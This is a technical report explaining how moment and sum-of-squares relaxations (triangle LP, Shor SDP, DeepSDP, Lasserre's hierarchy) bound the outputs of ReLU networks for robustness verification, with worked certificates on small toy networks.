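# Moment and Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies for Bounding the Outputs of ReLU Neural Networks

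## Turning a question about a ReLU network into a polynomial problem

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Its other operations are addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. These networks can classify images and control machines, but a tiny change to the input can sometimes change the output a great deal. Engineers who want to use one in a car or an aircraft therefore need a guarantee that covers every input in some range. Testing cannot provide this guarantee because the range contains infinitely many inputs. The field that looks for such guarantees is called neural network verification.

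One approach rewrites the network as polynomial equations and inequalities, then applies the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of convex optimization problems that Jean Bernard Lasserre devised for polynomial problems in general. Each problem in the sequence gives a bound on the output. The bounds approach the true value along the sequence, but the problems quickly grow in size.

### The verification problem

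A feed-forward ReLU network takes a list of numbers u, its input, and passes it through L layers. Layer k computes

v⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(v⁽ᵏ⁾), starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = u.

The weights W and biases b are fixed after training, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry is a neuron with input v and output x. A final linear map y = Ax⁽ᴸ⁾ + a produces the network's outputs.

Each input uᵢ lies between a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit hᵢ, so the allowed inputs form a box. The verification problem is to find γ*, the largest value that a chosen linear function cᵀy takes over this box. Replacing c with −c and solving the same problem gives the negative of the smallest value.

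Checking a classifier's robustness reduces to maximizing differences between its outputs over a box of inputs. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. We start with a correctly classified image and let every pixel change by at most ε, which gives a box of possible images. For each wrong class, we maximize that class's score minus the correct class's score over the box. If every maximum is negative, the classifier gives the correct answer for every image in the box. Handwritten digits have ten classes, so this takes nine maximizations per image.

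The running example is a toy network that comes, up to scaling, from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, two neurons x₁ = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) and x₂ = ReLU(u₁ − u₂), and the output y = x₁ + x₂. The output is 2u₁ where both neurons are on, and u₁ + u₂ or u₁ − u₂ where only one is on. All three expressions are at most 2, so γ* = 2.

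### The network as polynomials

The function max(0, v) has a kink at v = 0 and is not a polynomial. Its graph, however, is exactly the set of points that satisfy three polynomial conditions:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ v, x(x − v) = 0.

The equation and inequalities together represent the ReLU exactly. The equation allows only x = 0 or x = v, and the inequalities rule out the wrong value. If v is positive, x = 0 would violate x ≥ v, so x = v. If v is negative, x = v would violate x ≥ 0, so x = 0. If v is zero, the two values are the same.

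The box constraint can also be written as a quadratic inequality. The limits ℓ ≤ u ≤ h hold exactly when (u − ℓ)(u − h) ≤ 0, which expands to u² ≤ (ℓ + h)u − ℓh. This form bounds u² from above, which matters below.

Imposing the three conditions on every neuron, with v replaced by its linear expression in the previous layer's outputs, gives a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), in which the objective and all constraints are polynomials of degree at most two. With n inputs and N neurons, it has n + N variables, N quadratic equations and 2N linear inequalities, plus the box constraints on the inputs. Its optimal value is exactly γ*, so it is as hard to solve as the original problem, and the difficulty now comes from the N quadratic equations.

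Interval arithmetic makes some of those equations easy to remove by giving a range for each neuron's input. The lower end of the range is the bias plus the sum of each positive weight times the lower limit of the corresponding neuron in the previous layer and each negative weight times the upper limit. The upper end swaps the two limits. A neuron always outputs x = 0 if its range lies at or below zero, and x = v if its range lies at or above zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a linear equation replaces its three conditions. Only the unstable neurons, whose range straddles zero, keep the quadratic equation. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, call these neurons "undecided" and eliminate all the others before building any relaxation.

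In the toy network, both neuron inputs range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. If the box is shrunk to u₁ in [0.5, 1] and u₂ in [−0.2, 0.2], both inputs are at least 0.3. The network is then y = 2u₁, and no quadratic equation is left.

The intervals are exact in the first hidden layer. In deeper layers they become too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons share inputs. In the toy network it gives 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, hence y ≤ 4, which is twice the true maximum. Wide intervals also leave some neurons classified as unstable even though they never switch.

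A network with k unstable neurons has up to 2ᵏ combinations of branches. Exact verifiers search through these combinations, and their worst-case running time is exponential in the size of the network.

### Safe bounds and loose bounds

The alternative to an exact search is a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original and is usually larger. Maximizing over a larger set cannot give a smaller value, so the relaxation's optimum is an upper bound on γ*. In the robustness problem, a negative bound for every wrong class proves that the image is safe, even if the relaxation is crude.

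A positive bound is inconclusive because either the network may be vulnerable or the maximum may be at one of the extra points, which no input produces. For example, the toy network satisfies the specification y ≤ 2.5, but interval arithmetic cannot confirm this because its bound is 4. The gap between the bound and γ* determines how many safe networks a method fails to certify.

### The triangle relaxation

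The simplest useful relaxation handles one neuron at a time. If v lies in [ℓ, h] with ℓ < 0 < h, keep the two linear inequalities x ≥ 0 and x ≥ v, drop the quadratic equation, and put in its place the chord that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph:

x ≤ h(v − ℓ)/(h − ℓ).

The allowed region is a triangle. All constraints are linear, so bounding the output of the whole network becomes a linear program (LP), which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. For the toy network the chords are xᵢ ≤ vᵢ/2 + 1. Adding them gives y ≤ u₁ + 2, so the bound is 3.

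The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph when only the interval for v is known. But v is a sum over many inputs, and the triangle can be looser than a convex relaxation that takes those inputs into account. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) proves that, for a single neuron with n inputs, the triangle can let x exceed the tightest convex limit by an amount that grows in proportion to n. The triangle relaxation also treats each neuron separately. In the toy network, its solution has u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and both neurons at 1.5, each at the top of its own triangle.

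### Semidefinite programs and the Shor relaxation

A semidefinite program (SDP) optimizes a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. The problem is convex, and general-purpose solvers find its optimum.

To relax the QCQP to an SDP, we put the constant 1 and all the variables into one column vector, s = (1, u, x), and form the matrix P = ssᵀ. The entries of P are the pairwise products of the entries of s, so its first row contains 1 and the variables themselves. Every constraint of the QCQP is linear in the entries of P. For example, x₁(x₁ − u₁ − u₂) = 0 means that the entry for x₁² equals the sum of the entries for x₁u₁ and x₁u₂. A matrix P can be written as ssᵀ, with 1 as the first entry of s, exactly when it is positive semidefinite,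 has a 1 in its top-left corner and has rank one. Only the rank condition is not convex, and dropping it gives an SDP called the Shor relaxation. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) traces this way of bounding a QCQP to Naum Shor.

Any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the corner contains the average values and average products of some random choice of u and x. So the Shor relaxation admits extra points where the network's equations hold on average but need not hold for any single draw. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) attributes the relaxation's gap to this. It factors the matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and notes that x(x − v) can be positive in one piece and negative in another while the total is zero.

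For the toy network one can solve the relaxation by hand, with a geometric picture from Raghunathan and colleagues. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some vectors. The constant 1 corresponds to a unit vector e, each variable corresponds to a vector, and the variable's value is that vector's component along e. The equation x(x − v) = 0 makes the vector x perpendicular to x − v, so x lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from 0 to v. The largest component along e on that sphere is (e·v + ‖v‖)/2. For both neurons together this gives

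y ≤ e·u₁ + (‖u₁ + u₂‖ + ‖u₁ − u₂‖)/2.

The quadratic form of the box constraints gives ‖u₁‖ ≤ 1 and ‖u₂‖ ≤ 1, so the first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths in brackets sum to 2‖u₁‖² + 2‖u₂‖² ≤ 4, so the lengths sum to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, attained when u₁ = e and u₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e.

The maximum of y is 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4, the triangle relaxation 3, and the Shor relaxation 2.414. The Shor relaxation can therefore certify y ≤ 2.5 but not y ≤ 2.2, although both are true.

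The Shor relaxation is not always tighter than the triangle. For a single neuron whose input ranges over [−1, 4], at the input value v = 0, the triangle allows x up to 0.8 and the Shor relaxation allows x up to 1. The Shor relaxation's advantage appears once several neurons share inputs, and it can be large. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one hidden layer of m neurons with random ±1 weights, d inputs in [−1, 1] and the sum of the neurons as objective. They prove that the LP bound is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

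### First uses on networks

Raghunathan and colleagues were the first to apply this relaxation to ReLU networks of any depth. They also added the quadratic interval limits for the hidden neurons as well as the inputs, and without the limits on hidden neurons the certificates were worthless. Their hardest test was a handwritten-digit network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained to resist attacks but not for any particular certificate. On 1,000 test images with ε = 0.1, the SDP failed to certify 18%, and the triangle LP failed to certify any. An attack succeeded on 9%, so the true share of vulnerable images is between 9% and 18%. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the relaxation gap and how much from a weak attack. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a 4-core machine, and the LP took about 5.

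A year later came DeepSDP, from Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. It starts from the opposite end. Instead of a matrix of products, its unknowns are weights: multiply each known quadratic fact about the network by a weight, add everything up, and look for weights that turn the sum into a proof of the bound. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as the dual of the Shor-type SDP, that is, the same problem seen from the side of proofs. DeepSDP also adds one fact about pairs of neurons. The slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1, so for neurons i and j

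(xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ − vᵢ + vⱼ) ≤ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared upper bounds on random networks with 10 inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. They computed the exact values with mixed-integer programming, an exhaustive method that they could run only for one and two layers.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
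| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

Both SDPs give much better bounds than the LP, and their bounds are close to each other. With one layer, they are nearly exact. With two, DeepSDP's bound is about 24% too high, and for deeper networks the gap can't be determined from the table. DeepSDP is the usual first-order baseline that higher-order relaxations need to improve on.

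LPs are still used because they take little computation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for SDP relaxations at around 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware acceleration. Methods that propagate linear bounds from layer to layer run on networks with millions of neurons, though their bounds loosen quickly as the input box grows and more neurons become unstable.

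### What the first order leaves out

In the toy network, xᵢ − vᵢ is nonnegative for each neuron, so the product (x₁ − v₁)(x₂ − v₂) is nonnegative for every input. The Shor relaxation does not enforce this. In the matrix that attains 2.414, the entries for this product add up to about −0.207, a value no network can produce. The matrix also satisfies the triangle's chords and DeepSDP's slope condition, so neither removes it. This agrees with the finding of Fazlyab and colleagues that the slope condition tightened their bounds across layers but not between neurons of the same layer.

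The missing inequality is quadratic, so one can add it by hand. This lowers the bound, but it stays above 2.3. Brown and colleagues required all such pairwise products to be nonnegative and added the squares of the network's linear equations as constraints. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, this relaxation was often exact, while the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues never was. These networks were tiny, however, and the toy example shows that pairwise products of this kind can still leave a gap. Products of three or four quantities have no entry in the matrix. Which facts about several neurons at once does the Shor relaxation miss, and can they be added systematically until the gap closes?

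## How the hierarchy works, on a network with two neurons

Lasserre's hierarchy enlarges the Shor relaxation's matrix step by step to include products of more than two variables. *The Moment-SOS hierarchy* (Lasserre, 2024) traces the method to papers from 2000 to 2003 by Lasserre and by Pablo Parrilo, who turned earlier ideas of Shor and Yurii Nesterov into a systematic procedure with a convergence guarantee.

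A network with one input and two neurons is small enough to check every step by hand. The input u lies in [−1, 1], the neurons are x₁ = ReLU(u) and x₂ = ReLU(u − ½), and the objective is x₁ − 2x₂. The objective is 0 for u < 0, u for 0 ≤ u ≤ ½, and 1 − u for u > ½, where the second neuron is active. The true maximum is γ* = ½, at the second neuron's kink, u = ½.

As polynomials, the network and its input box consist of five inequalities,

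x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ − u ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ − u + ½ ≥ 0, 1 − u² ≥ 0,

and two equations,

x₁(x₁ − u) = 0, x₂(x₂ − u + ½) = 0.

The triangle relaxation gives a bound of ¾. Its chord for the first neuron allows x₁ to be as large as (u + 1)/2, which is ¾ at u = ½, and x₂ can still be zero at that u.

### From points to averages

Suppose we draw the input at random. The average of the objective cannot exceed its maximum, and a distribution that always picks the best input reaches that maximum. Maximizing the average over all distributions therefore gives the same answer as maximizing the objective over all inputs. This helps because the average of a polynomial is a linear function of the averages of its monomials, such as E[u], E[u²] and E[ux₁], which are called the moments of the distribution.

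A distribution has infinitely many moments, and no simple test decides whether a list of numbers comes from a distribution on the network's graph. The relaxation of order d therefore keeps only the monomials of degree at most 2d and imposes conditions that every genuine distribution satisfies. A list of pseudo-moments assigns one number to each of these monomials, with the number 1 for the constant monomial. For a polynomial p, E[p] is the value we get by replacing each monomial in p with its number. The conditions are:

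- E[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p of degree at most d.
- E[g·p²] ≥ 0 for every inequality g ≥ 0 and every polynomial p for which g·p² has degree at most 2d.
- E[h·m] = 0 for every equation h = 0 and every monomial m for which h·m has degree at most 2d.

The first condition covers infinitely many polynomials p, but a single matrix can express it. The moment matrix M has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most d, and its entry in row m and column m′ is E[m·m′]. If c is the vector of coefficients of p, then E[p²] = cᵀMc, so the condition holds exactly when M is positive semidefinite. Likewise, the second condition holds exactly when the localizing matrix of g, whose entries are E[g·m·m′], is positive semidefinite. For g = x₂ − u + ½, for example, the entry in row u and column x₁ is E[ux₁x₂] − E[u²x₁] + ½E[ux₁].

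These entries are linear in the pseudo-moments, so maximizing E[x₁ − 2x₂] under the three conditions is a semidefinite program. Its optimum is an upper bound on γ*, because the moments of every genuine distribution satisfy the conditions. Raising the order adds conditions and removes none, so the bound never gets looser.

### Order 1 gives ¾

At order 1, the rows of the moment matrix correspond to 1, u, x₁ and x₂, so the matrix is 4 × 4. A linear inequality times the square of a linear polynomial p has degree 3, which exceeds the limit of 2, so p must be a constant and each localizing matrix is a single number. Each inequality therefore only has to hold on average, for example E[x₂ − u + ½] ≥ 0. The result is the same as the Shor relaxation.

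These pseudo-moments satisfy every condition:

| | 1 | u | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | ½ | ¾ | 0 |
| **u** | ½ | 1 | ¾ | 0 |
| **x₁** | ¾ | ¾ | ¾ | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron's equation holds because E[x₁²] = E[ux₁] = ¾. The second neuron's equation holds because every term in it contains x₂. The inequalities hold because E[x₁ − u] is ¼, E[x₁] is ¾, and E[x₂], E[x₂ − u + ½] and E[1 − u²] are all zero. The objective is E[x₁] − 2E[x₂] = ¾.

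This matrix contains the moments of a random draw, so it is positive semidefinite. With probability ¾, u = 1 and x₁ = 1, and with probability ¼, u = −1 and x₁ = 0. In both cases x₂ = 0. The first neuron is correct in both cases, but the second is wrong at u = 1, where its output should be ½. The quantity x₂ − u + ½ equals −½ at u = 1, which violates the inequality, and 3/2 at u = −1. Its weighted average is zero. Order 1 constrains only this average, so the slack at u = −1 offsets the violation at u = 1.

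### The dual problem searches for a proof

The matrix shows that the order-1 bound is at least ¾. To show that it is no larger, we need a proof that x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ ¾ using only what order 1 allows. The dual of the moment relaxation is the search for such a proof. It looks for the smallest γ for which

γ − objective = σ₀ + Σ σⱼgⱼ + Σ τᵣhᵣ

holds as an identity between polynomials. Here σ₀ and the σⱼ are sums of squares, the gⱼ are the inequalities, the hᵣ are the equations and the τᵣ are arbitrary polynomials. In the formulation of Azuma and colleagues, order d means that σ₀ and every product on the right have degree at most 2d.

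Such an identity is a certificate that the objective is at most γ at every point that satisfies the constraints, because at those points σ₀ and every σⱼgⱼ are nonnegative and every τᵣhᵣ is zero. A reader can check it by expanding both sides, without trusting the program that found it. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies certificates of this type to neural networks.

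For order 1 the certificate is

¾ − x₁ + 2x₂ = ¼(1 + u − 2x₁)² + ¼(1 − u²) + ½(x₂ − u + ½) + (3/2)x₂ − x₁(x₁ − u).

The square expands to ¼ + ½u − x₁ + ¼u² + x₁² − ux₁. The last term on the right cancels x₁² − ux₁, and ¼(1 − u²) cancels ¼u² and adds ¼. This leaves ½ + ½u − x₁. Adding ½(x₂ − u + ½) removes u and leaves ¾ − x₁ + ½x₂, and adding (3/2)x₂ gives the left side.

The same identity shows that no list of pseudo-moments can give E[x₁ − 2x₂] a value above ¾. When E is applied to both sides, the conditions of the relaxation make each term on the right nonnegative, so E[x₁ − 2x₂] ≤ ¾. The table above reaches ¾, so the order-1 bound is exactly ¾, and every term on the right must average to zero under the table's pseudo-moments. For the squared term, this means that vᵀMv = 0, where M is the moment matrix and v = (1, 1, −2, 0) holds the coefficients of the squared polynomial.

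A computer can search for certificates because sums of squares have a matrix form. Let z be the list of monomials of degree at most d. A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz for some positive semidefinite matrix Q. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda, 2026) calls Q a Gram matrix. Comparing coefficients on the two sides of the identity gives linear equations in the entries of the Gram matrices, the coefficients of the τᵣ, and γ. For the monomial u² at order 1, for instance, the Gram entry for u·u must equal the weight on 1 − u², and both are ¼ in the example above. The search is therefore a semidefinite program too.

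Restricting to sums of squares makes the problem tractable. Lasserre notes that testing whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is hard, while testing whether it is a sum of squares requires solving only one semidefinite program. But some nonnegative polynomials, such as Motzkin's polynomial s⁴t² + s²t⁴ + 1 − 3s²t², are not sums of squares.

The moment side and the certificate side usually have the same optimum, but this needs a condition. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) assumes strictly feasible solutions on both sides, which on the moment side means a positive definite matrix. The ReLU equations rule this out from order 2 on, since they force E[(x₁² − ux₁)²] = 0. Whether or not the two optima are equal, any certificate gives a valid bound if its identity holds exactly, even if the solver stopped early. A numerical solver rounds its output, so the identity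 holds only up to a small remainder, and a rigorous bound has to add the largest value of that remainder over the allowed region.

### Order 2 gives ½

At order 2 the rows of the moment matrix correspond to all monomials of degree at most 2:

1, u, x₁, x₂, u², ux₁, ux₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂².

The order-2 moment matrix is 10 × 10 and contains 35 moments of degree up to 4, compared with 10 moments at order 1. Each of the five inequalities has a 4 × 4 localizing matrix, with rows 1, u, x₁ and x₂. Multiplying each equation by the ten monomials of degree at most 2 gives ten linear conditions on the moments. These conditions make two rows of the moment matrix redundant. The row for x₁² equals the row for ux₁, and the row for x₂² equals the row for ux₂ minus half the row for x₂. Deleting these two rows and the matching columns leaves an 8 × 8 matrix that imposes the same constraint.

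The larger localizing matrices rule out the random draw that gave ¾. For g = x₂ − u + ½, the diagonal entry in row x₁ is E[x₁²g]. The weight x₁² is 1 at u = 1, where the draw violates the inequality, and 0 at u = −1, where it has slack. The entry is therefore ¾ · (−½) = −⅜, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative diagonal entry. The next certificate shows that no other choice of higher moments satisfies the constraints with the same first and second moments.

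With q = ½ − x₁ + x₂, the certificate is

½ − x₁ + 2x₂ = 2q² + 4q²·x₁ + 4x₂²·(x₁ − u) + (1 + 2x₁ − 2u)²·x₂ + 4x₁²·(x₂ − u + ½) − 4x₁·x₁(x₁ − u) + (4u − 2 − 8x₁)·x₂(x₂ − u + ½).

The first term is σ₀. The next four are the linear inequalities, each multiplied by a square. The last two are the equations, each multiplied by a factor that may take either sign. The terms expand as follows.

| Term | Expansion |
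|---|---|
| 2q² | ½ − 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁² − 4x₁x₂ + 2x₂² |
| 4q²·x₁ | x₁ − 4x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₁³ − 8x₁²x₂ + 4x₁x₂² |
| 4x₂²·(x₁ − u) | 4x₁x₂² − 4ux₂² |
| (1 + 2x₁ − 2u)²·x₂ | x₂ + 4x₁x₂ − 4ux₂ + 4x₁²x₂ − 8ux₁x₂ + 4u²x₂ |
| 4x₁²·(x₂ − u + ½) | 2x₁² + 4x₁²x₂ − 4ux₁² |
| −4x₁·x₁(x₁ − u) | −4x₁³ + 4ux₁² |
| (4u − 2 − 8x₁)·x₂(x₂ − u + ½) | −x₂ − 4x₁x₂ + 4ux₂ − 2x₂² − 8x₁x₂² + 4ux₂² + 8ux₁x₂ − 4u²x₂ |

The constant is ½. The coefficients of x₁ add to −2 + 1 = −1, and those of x₂ add to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. All other terms cancel. The coefficients add to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 for x₁², −4 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 0 for x₁x₂, −8 + 4 + 4 = 0 for x₁²x₂, and 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 for x₁x₂². Each remaining monomial appears twice with opposite signs. The order-2 bound is therefore at most ½, and since it cannot be below γ* = ½, it is exactly ½.

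A second table gives the terms' values on the network itself, where the equations hold, so their terms are zero. The term 4x₂²(x₁ − u) is also zero there, because x₁ = u whenever the second neuron is on. It is included only to cancel cubic terms in the expansion.

| Input | ½ − x₁ + 2x₂ | 2q² | 4q²·x₁ | 4x₁²(x₂ − u + ½) | (1 + 2x₁ − 2u)²·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
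| 0 ≤ u ≤ ½ | ½ − u | 2(½ − u)² | 4u(½ − u)² | 4u²(½ − u) | 0 |
| u ≥ ½ | u − ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | u − ½ |

At u = ¼, the three middle terms are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to the required ¼. To the right of the kink at u = ½, a single term gives the full value. No single polynomial in u equals ½ − x₁ + 2x₂ on both sides of the kink. The certificate can match it on both sides because x₂ is zero to the left of the kink and x₂ − u + ½ is zero to the right.

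Order 2 allows multipliers of degree 2, which order 1 did not. At order 1, the weight on x₂ ≥ u − ½ was the constant ½. At order 2, it is 4x₁², which is zero while the first neuron is off and then grows with u. A square multiplier can thus give an inequality more weight at the inputs where it matters, so slack at other inputs no longer offsets a violation. The certificate does not use the box constraint, since x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ ½ for every real u.

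The solution of the order-2 relaxation also gives the best input. Every term of the certificate must average to zero at an optimal solution. Together with the conditions on the localizing matrices, this forces E[u] = ½ and E[u²] = ¼, so the variance of u is zero and the input is ½. Magron and Wang give a general version of this test. For quadratic constraints, the relaxation is exact if the moment matrix for monomials up to some degree has the same rank as the moment matrix for monomials up to one degree less. That rank is the number of optimal points that one can extract. For this network, the ranks at order 1 are 2 and 1, so the test fails. In one of their examples, a minimization problem, order 1 gives −3 and order 2 gives the true minimum, −2. The rank at order 2 is 3, so there are three optimal points.

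### Why the bounds converge

The hierarchy relies on a 1993 theorem of Mihai Putinar. The theorem guarantees that a polynomial has a certificate of the form above, for some degree, if it is strictly positive at every point that satisfies the constraints and the constraints meet a boundedness condition. Theorems of this type, about positive polynomials, have the German name Positivstellensatz.

For any ε > 0, the polynomial γ* + ε − objective is strictly positive on the allowed region, so the hierarchy proves the bound γ* + ε at some order. The bounds therefore converge to γ* as the order grows. The theorem does not give the order needed for a given ε.

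The boundedness condition, called Archimedean, holds if there is a number N such that N minus the sum of the squares of all variables has a certificate from the constraints. This is stronger than requiring a bounded region, because it depends on how one writes the constraints. For instance, the region s ≥ ½, t ≥ ½, st ≤ 1 is bounded, but these three inequalities do not meet the condition. The usual remedy, which Magron and Wang recommend, as do Chen and colleagues, is to add the inequality N − Σz² ≥ 0, with N large enough that it excludes no feasible point.

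ReLU networks with a quadratic box constraint meet the condition without this addition. For any neuron,

v² − x² = (v − x)² − 2·x(x − v),

so the constraints certify that x² is at most v². The input v is a linear function of the previous layer, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whose proof is itself a sum of squares, bounds v² by the squares of that layer's outputs. Starting from the box, one can work through the network in this way. In the two-neuron example it gives

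1 − x₁² = (1 − u²) + (u − x₁)² − 2x₁(x₁ − u),

and a similar identity for 5/2 − x₂². Adding these to 1 − u² ≥ 0 yields N = 9/2.

Putinar's theorem requires strict positivity, but γ* − objective is zero at the maximum. Convergence may therefore take infinitely many steps. An example from Magron and Wang shows how. Minimize st over the unit square, with the constraints s(1 − s) ≥ 0 and t(1 − t) ≥ 0. The minimum is 0. Order 1 proves only st ≥ −⅛, through

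st + ⅛ = ½(s + t − ½)² + ½s(1 − s) + ½t(1 − t).

Higher orders give bounds as close to 0 as desired, but no order has a certificate for st ≥ 0. If there were one, then st = σ₀ + σ₁s(1 − s) + σ₂t(1 − t), where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are sums of squares. On the edge t = 0 the left side is zero, so σ₀ and σ₁ vanish there, and a sum of squares that vanishes at t = 0 is divisible by t². Likewise, σ₀ and σ₂ vanish on the edge s = 0 and are divisible by s². Every monomial on the right then has degree at least 3, so the right side can't equal st, which has degree 2.

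In the two-neuron example, the hierarchy reaches the exact value at order 2. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that this happens after finitely many steps for generic polynomials, meaning all except a negligible set of coefficient choices. The coefficients in the ReLU equation x(x − v) = 0 may be among those exceptions, so the theorem does not guarantee an exact value after finitely many steps for ReLU networks.

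### Certificates that multiply constraints together

A Putinar certificate gives each constraint its own multiplier and never multiplies two constraints together. This is a handicap on the unit square, because the certificate cannot directly use st ≥ 0, which follows from s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0.

Krivine–Stengle certificates, named after Jean-Louis Krivine and Gilbert Stengle, use such products and no squares. First scale every inequality so that gⱼ lies between 0 and 1 on the allowed region. The certificate then has the form

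γ − objective = Σ c · (a product of powers of the gⱼ and the 1 − gⱼ),

where each coefficient c is a nonnegative number. For a fixed degree, the only unknowns are γ and the numbers c, so the search is a linear program. These certificates also converge, under a similar boundedness condition. Chen and colleagues describe the linear programs as cheaper than the semidefinite ones, but less effective on combinatorial problems and unable to reach the exact optimum of a continuous problem in finitely many steps.

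That last claim holds whenever the optimum lies at a point where no constraint is tight, but not in general, since st ≥ 0 on the square is an exact certificate of degree 2. For example, the minimum of u² on [−1, 1] is 0, at u = 0. The products of 1 − u and 1 + u are all positive at u = 0, so no nonnegative combination of them can equal u², which is 0 there. With products of degree up to an even number n, the best lower bound is −1/(n − 1), so degree 10 gives −1/9. A sum-of-squares certificate gives the exact bound of 0, because u² is already a square.

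One can also allow squares and products of constraints together. For the two-neuron network this gives an exact certificate with no term above degree 2:

½ − x₁ + 2x₂ = 2q² + 2·x₁(x₂ − u + ½) + 2·x₂(x₁ − u) + x₂ − 2·x₁(x₁ − u) − 2·x₂(x₂ − u + ½).

The second and third terms on the right are each a product of two inequalities, one from each neuron. Adding the constraints that these two products are nonnegative to the Shor relaxation would close the gap with a 4 × 4 matrix. The relaxation of Brown and colleagues already contains these constraints, since it requires all pairwise products of this kind to be nonnegative. DeepSDP's slope condition also closes the gap. The inputs of the two neurons differ by ½, so the condition becomes (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂ − ½) ≤ 0, which keeps x₁ − x₂ between 0 and ½. Up to multiples of the two equations, its left side is the negative of the sum of the two products.

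So order 2 is more than this network needs, and adding the right products by hand gives the answer with less computation. On the two-input toy network, however, adding the missing product by hand did not close the gap. The hierarchy doesn't require guessing which products to add, because each order includes every multiplier up to its degree.

### What "order 2" means in different papers

Researchers number these relaxations in two ways that differ by a factor of two. This report follows Azuma and colleagues and Magron and Wang, for whom the relaxation of order d has a moment matrix indexed by monomials of degree up to d and certificates of degree up to 2d. Order 2 therefore allows certificates of degree at most 4. Counting by the degree of the multipliers also gives 2, because the multipliers of linear and quadratic inequalities then have degree at most 2. Theoretical computer scientists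 usually count by the degree of the certificate, so they call the same relaxation degree-4 sum-of-squares.

Numbering by order and numbering by degree can appear side by side. Lasserre calls the moment matrix of order n the degree-n matrix, but calls the matching set of certificates the degree-2n one. Chen and colleagues compare their method HR-2, where the 2 is an order, with the linear programs LipOpt-3 and LipOpt-4, where the number is the degree of a Krivine–Stengle certificate. Order 2 corresponds to degree 4, so the counterpart of HR-2 by degree is LipOpt-4.

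## Splitting the hierarchy along the layers of a network

The order-2 moment matrix of the two-neuron network has a row for x₁x₂, although the objective only adds x₁ and x₂ and each ReLU constraint involves u and one neuron. In a deep network, most rows similarly represent products of neurons that are several layers apart and share no constraint. Omitting these rows splits one large matrix into several small ones, which makes a higher order computationally feasible, but choosing the rows carelessly can make the bound very loose.

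### The graph of interacting variables

The problem's variables are the nodes of a graph, in which an edge joins two variables if they occur together in a monomial of the objective or in the same constraint. If this graph has few edges, the problem has correlative sparsity. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. For the two-neuron network, the graph is the path x₁ – u – x₂, with maximal cliques {u, x₁} and {u, x₂}.

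The split relaxation gives each maximal clique its own moment matrix and requires the matrices to agree on the variables they share. This fails if the graph contains a long cycle. For example, suppose a, b, c and d each equal 1 or −1, and the objective is to minimize −ab − bc − cd + da. A value of −4 would need a = b = c = d and d = −a, which is impossible, so the true minimum is −2. The graph is a cycle of four nodes, and its maximal cliques are the four edges. The split relaxation can make a and b always equal, b and c always equal, c and d always equal, and d and a always opposite, with each variable equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each pair then has a valid distribution, and these distributions agree on every single variable, so the relaxation returns −4 at every order.

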